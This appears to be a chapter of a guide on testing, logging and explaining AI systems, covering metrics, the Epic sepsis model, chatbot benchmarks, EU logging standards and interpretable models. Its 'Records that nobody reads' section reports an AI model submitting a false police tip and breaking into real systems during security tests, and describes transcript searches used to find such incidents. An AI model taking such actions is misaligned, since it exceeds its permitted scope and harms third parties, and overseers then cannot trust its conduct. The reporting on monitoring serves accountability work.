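ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average prediction in band b − observed rate in band b|

The ECE here is about 0.02, or two percentage points, even though the model understates the risk of the riskiest borrowers by 15 points. A lender that used the model to price their loans would charge them far too little. The ECE is small because the large, safe band at the top of the table outweighs this error in the average. The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bands.

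A model can have a perfect ECE and be worthless. If it predicted 10% for every applicant, its average prediction would match the observed default rate exactly, and it couldn't tell anyone apart. The Brier score catches this, because it compares each prediction p with that person's outcome y (1 for a default, 0 for repayment):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.090, while the loan model scores about 0.058 if each applicant gets the average prediction of their band. So although the model barely beat "flag nobody" on accuracy, it is clearly better than predicting 10% for everyone when its probabilities are scored.

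### How a correct calculation can still mislead

This arithmetic assumes a fair test. A common flaw is leakage, where the model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in use. In the simplest case, a borrower has one loan in the training data and another in the test data, so the model may predict the second partly from what it learned about that person. Leakage can also come through an input. If the lender's files record the number of calls from the collections department, the model will predict defaults very well in the test, but that number is always zero when someone applies.

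Precision measured on an unrepresentative test set can be much higher than the precision users get. Suppose the provider tests the loan model on 5,000 defaulters and 5,000 reliable borrowers, perhaps to get a narrow interval for recall. With recall still at 66% and the false positive rate at 7%, the model catches 3,300 defaulters and wrongly flags 350 reliable borrowers. The provider can truthfully report a precision of 90%, but the lender will see 51% because only one in ten of its applicants defaults.

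A model's accuracy can change over time even if the model stays the same, because the people it scores may change. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from a widely used sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were probably sicker, but a hospital that relied on an accuracy figure from 2019 could not have known how many.

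Finally, a provider can run many tests and publish only the best result. If it measured the loan model on 20 separate samples with 100 defaulters each, the highest recall would typically be about 75%, although the true figure is 66%. Every number in the published result would be correct, so readers can detect the selection only if they know how many tests the provider ran, or if the provider committed to a metric and a test set beforehand.

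### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at their own institution in 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis similar to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. The model's AUC was 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert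 for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The developers had therefore trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating its accuracy figure, but the figure was of little use to a hospital, because clinicians miss some cases and an alert helps little once a patient is already on antibiotics.

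The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Later Michigan research, described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), led the researchers to suspect that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. This is similar to the lender's collections calls, except that the information is available when the model is used, but it comes from the clinicians the alert is supposed to help.

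Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced a relatively simple formula with a large set of decision trees, let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients, and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. The study's published figures therefore can't have prompted the work, though they may have influenced the new version.

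Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. In its own tests, Epic had found an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's figures largely matched the study's.

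The range across the four systems matters more to a hospital than the improvement. To catch 60% of cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model can't give reliable scores that early without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, recall there drops from 60% to about 42%.

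Measured accuracy also depends on how testers define the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. For the definition used in training, the calibration error was 0.05. That would be tolerable for the loan model, but only 2.9% of these patients had sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk, and hospitals cannot read a score of 60 as a 60% risk.

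*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the accuracy of a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most studies keep one score per patient, typically the highest, and test how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. On nearly 32,000 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, this method gave an AUC of 0.86. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly AUC is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it is probably too low for hospitals that tune the model. The Boston-area hospitals had not tuned it, and Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours with a locally trained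 version.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms caused later, useful alerts to be muted. A hospital that changes its alert settings may therefore need new accuracy figures even if the model hasn't changed.

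Outsiders measured and published a fault in this model, and a better version now exists. Yet in August 2025, four years after the study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version. None of these validations shows whether either version saves lives.

### What is different about testing language models

The test set for a chatbot is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with reference answers. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include the benchmark. Researchers call this form of leakage contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and would get 60% of the rest right, it scores 72%. The best protection is to write new questions and keep most of them secret, but then outsiders can't inspect them.

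A benchmark's answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. The questions were a selected set, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. But once models get most questions right, errors in the key can easily affect scores by more than the differences between models.

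Conventional scoring also rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model always does at least as well by guessing. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that this encourages models to make things up. OpenAI reported that, on a test of short factual questions, one of its models at the time answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. Another answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the first model ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

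One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If testers want an answer only when the model's confidence is above t, they can give one point for a right answer, give zero for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t. For t = 75%, the penalty is three points. The right value of t depends on the use, just as the lender's threshold does, so it is more useful to publish the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers and let readers apply their own penalty.

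Users could also allow for errors if chatbots were sure only when they were right. Testers can check this as they do for the loan model, by asking for a confidence with each answer and seeing whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They need the confidence for right answers as well as wrong ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's higher rate helps users spot errors only if its models hedged less often when they were right, which the study can't show because the researchers did not label the correct answers.

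### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their benchmark from questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The team ran each question six times on 18 models and published only 112 questions to limit contamination.

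On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the 16-answer measure.

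Part of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual average of 86% is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Asking again can show a user that an answer is unstable, but it won't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as miscounting the same mugs.

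The exam does not estimate how often chatbots fail on everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. This makes the set harder for models than ordinary easy questions. A single person working without aids got 90.8% of the tested questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the team had removed questions that people often failed. Nobody measured whether people could get 16 in a row. The consistency figure matters much more to a company that sends a chatbot thousands of similar invoices than to someone who asks it one question.

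Kelly and colleagues report their results with unusual care. Their 544 questions are not independent, because those in the same family resemble each other, so the team calculated error bars by resampling whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score is 97.8% ± 1.5 points and Gemini 4 Neon's is 96.8% ± 1.5, so the order of the top models on that measure is uncertain. Another language model graded the answers. The team then had a competitor's model audit the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

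They also report refusals separately from wrong answers, though they count both as failures, so readers who disagree with this rule can see how it affects the score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### A figure belongs to a configuration

Many language models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% for consistency with reasoning switched off and 44.7% at the high setting. A company that bought the model because of the 44.7% score, then switched reasoning off to save money, would be using the version that scored 8.0%.

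The accuracy of chatbots was publicly disputed before the US midterm elections of November 2026. A nonprofit commissioned a test of seven chatbots with questions that voters commonly type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

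NPR reported the findings in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar.

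Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A website's chatbot typically combines a model with hidden instructions and often a search tool, while a developer may get only the model. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* acknowledged in 2024 that testers don't always get the same answers from developer interfaces as from the websites. But the nonprofit did the right check, and unless its comparison was flawed, the interface is unlikely to explain an error rate of one in three. Publishing the comparison, with the number of questions and the differences found, would let others judge it.

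A single figure for "Claude" is also too broad, because Kelly and colleagues tested five models with that name and their consistency scores ran from 41.6% to 73.7%. The test date matters too, because companies change their products without renaming them. Microsoft responded to the voting test by saying it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure may already be out of date for Copilot. Results also varied by language, with the chatbots giving no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

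Even two tests of similar products in the same year can be hard to compare. In a study by the company Forum AI, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The chatbots may have improved between May and October, but the two studies also used different sets of chatbots, different questions, and probably different criteria for what counts as an error.

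### What an accuracy statement must contain

A reader can judge an accuracy figure only with certain facts beside it. At a minimum, these are:

- The exact version of the system and its settings, including the threshold or, for a language model, the reasoning setting, instructions, tools and interface.
- The outcome that counts as correct, who or what decided it, and whether the testers counted people, predictions or answers.
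- Where the test cases came from, their dates and number, how common the outcome was among them, which cases the testers left out, and how they kept the cases apart from the training data.
- All four counts from the confusion matrix at the threshold in use. For a language model, the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers, and how often repeated runs agree.
- An interval for each main figure, and the score of a simple alternative such as flagging nobody.
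- A calibration table, if anyone will read the scores as probabilities.
- Who ran the test, when, and how many other tests or metrics they tried.

Results for separate groups of people belong in the statement too, and need counts and intervals of their own.

One paragraph can cover most of this for the loan model. Version 3.1, with a threshold of 20%, scored 10,000 people who applied between January and June 2025, none of whom were in the training data. The lender approved them all, and 1,000 fell 90 days behind on payments within a year. The model flagged 660 of these (66%, interval 63–69%) and 630 of the 9,000 others (7%, interval 6.5–7.5%). Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.0% for flagging nobody. Among applicants with a predicted risk above 50%, the average prediction was 65%, but 80% defaulted. The lender's own staff ran the test once, in July 2026, and chose the metrics beforehand.

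## Keeping records that let a prediction be traced

An accuracy figure covers thousands of cases. When an applicant disputes a bank's refusal, someone has to reconstruct that one case, which is possible only if the bank and its supplier had already kept the right records.

### Build records and logs

Build records describe how developers made a system, and logs describe what it did in use. For the credit-scoring model that the Dublin company sells to the Vienna bank, the build records would cover:

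- where the 400,000 training loans came from, and which loans the developers left out
- the rule for labelling a loan as a default
- the version of the code that prepared the data and trained the model
- the version number and settings of each trained model
- the results of every test, with the version tested

Engineers call this chain from source data to finished model the model's lineage. A competent company already has most of the records, but they are often scattered across spreadsheets, code repositories and people's notebooks. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12 of the AI Act, recommends giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers so that someone can trace a model back to its data.

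A log is a series of time-stamped entries that the software writes automatically when something relevant happens, such as when it produces a new score. The entries will often be stored on the bank's servers. Tracing a score fully then takes both organisations, because the bank can see that version 3.1 produced it but only the Dublin company knows what went into that version.

### What a log entry should contain

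Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.50. Before the model runs, a data pipeline turns the credit agency's reply and the application form into the figures that the model needs. The log entry for one refused applicant might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Case | Application 20417 | Links the entry to the applicant's file |
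| Input | Hashes of the agency's reply and of the model's input figures | Shows whether stored copies are the originals |
| Model version | 3.1 | Leads to the build records |
| Pipeline version | 5.2 | Leads to the code that prepared the figures |
| Output | 0.60 | Gives the score itself |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Shows which rule applied that day |
| Human action | Officer 27 confirmed the refusal at 10:58, no reason entered | Shows who decided, and when |

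A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data gives a different code, and nobody has a practical way to calculate the data from the code. The log can therefore identify the model's input without containing the applicant's income. Hashes protect short, predictable data poorly, though. A date of birth has only about 40,000 plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. A hash is also useless to the investigator unless somebody kept the original data, because it can only confirm that a copy is correct.

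*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. This is stricter than Article 12, which has no such list for credit scoring. The tool also flags logs that nobody can link to a system version. However, a log could pass all these checks without recording the threshold.

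### Tracing one refusal

The applicant has had loans and credit cards for eleven years, has always paid on time, and asks the bank to look again. An investigator with access to both companies' records could proceed like this:

1. The log entry shows a score of 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, so the refusal followed the bank's rule.
2. The stored copy of the model's input matches its hash. It gives the length of the applicant's credit history as 0 months.
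3. The credit agency's original reply also matches its hash, but there the field is blank. The agency sent no figure, so the zero must have come from the pipeline.
4. The pipeline was version 5.2. The code history shows that a developer released it on 3 September to clear a backlog of applications that earlier versions had set aside for manual checking because a field was blank. Version 5.2 stores a zero instead.
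5. The build records for model 3.1 show that its developers had removed loans with blank histories from the training and test data. In that data, a zero always meant a first-time borrower.

The last step matters beyond this case because it means the model's published accuracy does not cover people with blank histories. The investigator can also search the log for other applicants with blank histories. If 240 of the 9,600 applications the bank scored with version 5.2 had blank histories, it might find that it refused 70 of them. Most of those 70 people have probably not complained, since they have no way of knowing about the zero.

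The investigator would have to guess which software was running that morning if the log didn't include the pipeline version. And if the agency's original reply were missing, the zero would look like real information about the applicant.

The records show that a false zero went in and 0.60 came out, but not why the model computed 0.60. The applicant's card balances might account for most of the score, in which case the bank would have refused the applicant even with the correct history. To find out how much the zero contributed, the investigator has to examine the model's calculation.

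### The draft European logging standard

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the AI Act uses the word "traceability" only once and never defines it. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026), would fill that gap.

The draft defines traceability broadly, as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", from specification to retirement. A note then gives a narrower meaning for Article 12. The logs must record how the system was functioning in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

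This narrower test might not help the Vienna applicant. If the Dublin company sold pipeline 5.2 as part of its product, the system ran as sold and was used as intended, on consumer loans. Someone could confirm this from the logs without being able to find the false zero. The note also leaves out deployers and the people affected, although the draft elsewhere lists helping deployers monitor the system as one purpose of logging.

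The draft's definition of an event is more helpful. It covers any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change "which does not occur". A credit agency's reply that arrives without the expected figure is therefore an event, and so is a change in data quality. If 4% of applicants had a recorded history of zero before 3 September and 6.5% did afterwards, a log of that share could have revealed the fault before anyone complained.

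No system can log every change, so the provider has to choose. The draft groups the events to log by what they are for:

- analysing hazardous situations that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- spotting possible substantial modifications of the system
- monitoring the product after its sale
- helping deployers monitor its operation

It adds detailed rules for remote biometric identification and requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log. Reassessment is sensible because a provider that fixed its list before release would probably have left out blank credit histories.

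### How ISO/IEC 24970 fits in

prEN 18229-1 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the engineering. The standard's 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes the parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. It also lists the events that should trigger an entry, which can come from ordinary operation (a user's request, an unusual input), automated monitoring (signs of an attack, bias or model drift) or human oversight. The provider must justify its criteria for choosing events and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory.

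*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists error codes, the failed operation, and any retries or fallbacks among the information to log. Pipeline 5.2 raised no error when it stored the zero. The log should have recorded the substitution if the developers treated it as a fallback, but it could easily have gone unrecorded if they considered it routine data cleaning.

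Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. The European draft has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, and a legal presumption of conformity would depend on this annex.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and in November DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the German version as a project (*Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, 2026). The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ended on 20 August, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, credit-scoring companies will have about six months with the finished text before the logging duty begins, so they would be wise to start from the drafts.

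### How much to log, and how long to keep it

Logging everything seems the safest policy, and it would cost little for a credit model. At 10 kilobytes per application, 100,000 applications a year would take up one gigabyte. The software can also be quick to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that installed an open-source logging tool for its language-model product in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Costs rise steeply for systems that process video or produce long transcripts, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can slow a system down.

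Privacy is the more serious objection. A full log of credit decisions duplicates thousands of people's financial data and records how each loan officer works. The team in *Engaged AI Governance* could tell which customer organisation had used its product but not which employee. Recording individual employees would have meant changing the login system and could have conflicted with data privacy. But if the bank's log didn't identify officers, the bank could not find out whether one of them confirms every refusal without reading the file.

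*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends restricting access by role, setting retention rules and providing a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. The bank could keep scores, versions and hashes in a log that its technical staff can search, and store applicants' data separately, where only someone handling a complaint can open it.

Retention involves the same conflict. Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, though banks may have to keep them longer under financial services law. Six months is too short to check a credit model. The loan test followed borrowers for a year, so a bank that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the scores to compare with the outcomes.

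Under the European draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including economic interference, even if the person is unaware of it. Discriminatory refusals may be discovered only years later, when someone compares groups of applicants. The rule rightly bases retention on when harm can be discovered, but it gives no end date, and the provider has to estimate in advance how long discovery will take. The bank could reasonably keep scores and versions for many years and delete most personal details much sooner.

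### Detecting changes to the log

A bank that faces a lawsuit has a motive to edit its logs. One protection is to chain the entries together, so that each contains a hash of its own contents and of the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash and those of all later entries no longer match. An insider with full access could recompute the chain, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. Anyone can then check the log against the auditor's copy of the hash.

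This method reveals changes made after the bank sent the hash. It can't reveal an event that the software never logged or a value that was false from the start, such as the applicant's zero, which would still have a valid hash.

Privacy measures can also make hashes harder to check. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that adds hashes of each input and output, then removes sensitive information before the record leaves the system. If the hash covers the original text, an auditor who receives only the redacted version can't check the hash. The platform could add a second hash of the redacted version, but somebody would still have to keep the original to prove what was removed.

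### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

The investigator can feed the stored figures into version 3.1 of the credit model again. If the result is 0.60, the record of the calculation is very likely complete. This check often fails with language models, even when the log contains the exact version and input.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because the software is usually designed to pick each word fragment at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Operators can switch this off by always taking the most probable fragment, but small differences in the probabilities remain because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its steps. On an ordinary computer, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the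 order of its additions. Occasionally this changes which fragment is most probable, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Most companies that use a chatbot rent it from a provider and can't make that change themselves. The provider may also retire the model version they used, which makes a rerun impossible.

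A log for a language model has to contain the output itself, along with the instructions, settings and any documents the software retrieved, because rerunning the model can't prove what it told a particular customer. Reruns are still useful for estimating how often a fault occurs. If a false statement appears in 3 of 20 reruns, its estimated rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%.

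### Agents that act through many tools and people

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a database. Suppose the bank adds one that collects payslips, writes to employers and fills in the application before the credit model runs. The credit model's log could be flawless even though the agent misread the applicant's income in an email. To connect the log to that error, every tool has to record the same case number. If one tool belongs to a company that doesn't record it, the trace may stop there. The AI Act offers little help with this because, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes, the Act treats a pipeline of several tools and a model as a single AI system, with one provider and one deployer.

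A complete list of an agent's steps can still omit the facts in dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message contained private data or who can retract it. Developers design such histories for debugging, and the people whose accounts or transactions changed often get no equivalent record.

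*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from how people and systems share work, and that ordinary logs miss them. It proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, what role the system claims and what role it plays, and who is responsible for the final decision. The log would also record when people check the system's work, how they repair misunderstandings, and what the system based its statements on. In the bank's case, such a log might show that the agent was supposed to collect documents but in practice decided which payslips counted.

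The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$800. The customer had a screenshot of the conversation, so the lack of a richer log did not prevent compensation. A richer log might have helped the airline notice the fault sooner, but these two examples can't show whether it would have.

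The paper's further claim that ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 is doubtful, because the article requires logs for monitoring the system and does not mention ownership of decisions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a stronger basis for requiring more in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A log can meet the recording duty and still fail to show that anyone could have intervened. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. It also quotes a more modest rule from OWASP, a software security organisation, that the log should record who approved each security-critical action an AI system initiates, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. That would be a good minimum for the bank's agent, and much easier to automate than judging what role the agent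 played.

### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

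The website had had a record of the tip since July. Anthropic presumably had one too, since it could describe the assignment. Neither record led anyone to alert the police for more than eleven weeks, although some of that time may have passed between Anthropic's discovery and its call. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The spam label was part of the reason in this case, because detectives might otherwise have spent time on the tip.

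*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, too many to read in full, and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August, when staff were gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator.

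Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about 85 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence that there were no others, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic also relied on its own model to judge that model's conduct, and a second reviewer from another developer would have made the result more convincing.

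The Vienna bank has an easier job because one in 40 of its applications since September had a blank history. A random sample of 100 log entries would include at least one of these with a probability of 92% (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). Whoever reads the sample would have to compare the model's input with the credit agency's reply, because the zero looks normal by itself. Random samples are a poor way to find something as rare as the false tip. For an agent, it makes more sense to pick out every entry in which it submitted a form, sent a message or spent money, and have someone check those within days.

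## Explaining a prediction from its inputs

To find out how much the false zero for credit history contributed to the applicant's score of 0.60, somebody has to look at the model's calculation. The Dublin company could have made this easy by building an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its calculation directly. Or it could have built an opaque model, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, and used a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards. Researchers call this kind of explanation post hoc.

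With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. A post hoc explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what the model computed, and the person who receives it usually can't tell.

### Generalised additive models

Logistic regression, a traditional method in credit scoring, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can read such a model, but it assumes that every extra month of credit history has the same effect. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

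g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, y is the outcome, and the training algorithm fits each curve f to the data. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, g is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.

Suppose β₀ is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of default. The applicant's credit history of 0 months adds 1.9 points, their income adds 0.5 and their card balances add 0.2. The total is 0.4, or a risk of 60%. A loan officer could see that the credit history accounted for most of the increase and read off the same curve what a history of 132 months would have contributed.

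A plain GAM can't represent interactions, such as card debt mattering more for people with low incomes. Developers can add terms for selected pairs of inputs, and people can view these terms as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version of this design, and *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released its first implementation. The training algorithm starts with flat curves. It fits a very small decision tree to one input and adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve, then does the same for the next input. It cycles through all the inputs many times, and each input's trees add up to a single curve.

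A model of this kind can still be too big to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) notes that an EBM with 300 inputs has at least 300 terms, and proposes shrinking many of them to zero in the hope of keeping accuracy comparable.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

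The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than those without asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk of death.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it but rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead, which let them correct the weight on asthma by hand.

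Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise terms on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A developer can delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero across the training patients, deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole.

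The model's curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. This resembles the Vienna applicant's credit history, except that here people found the false zeros by examining the model.

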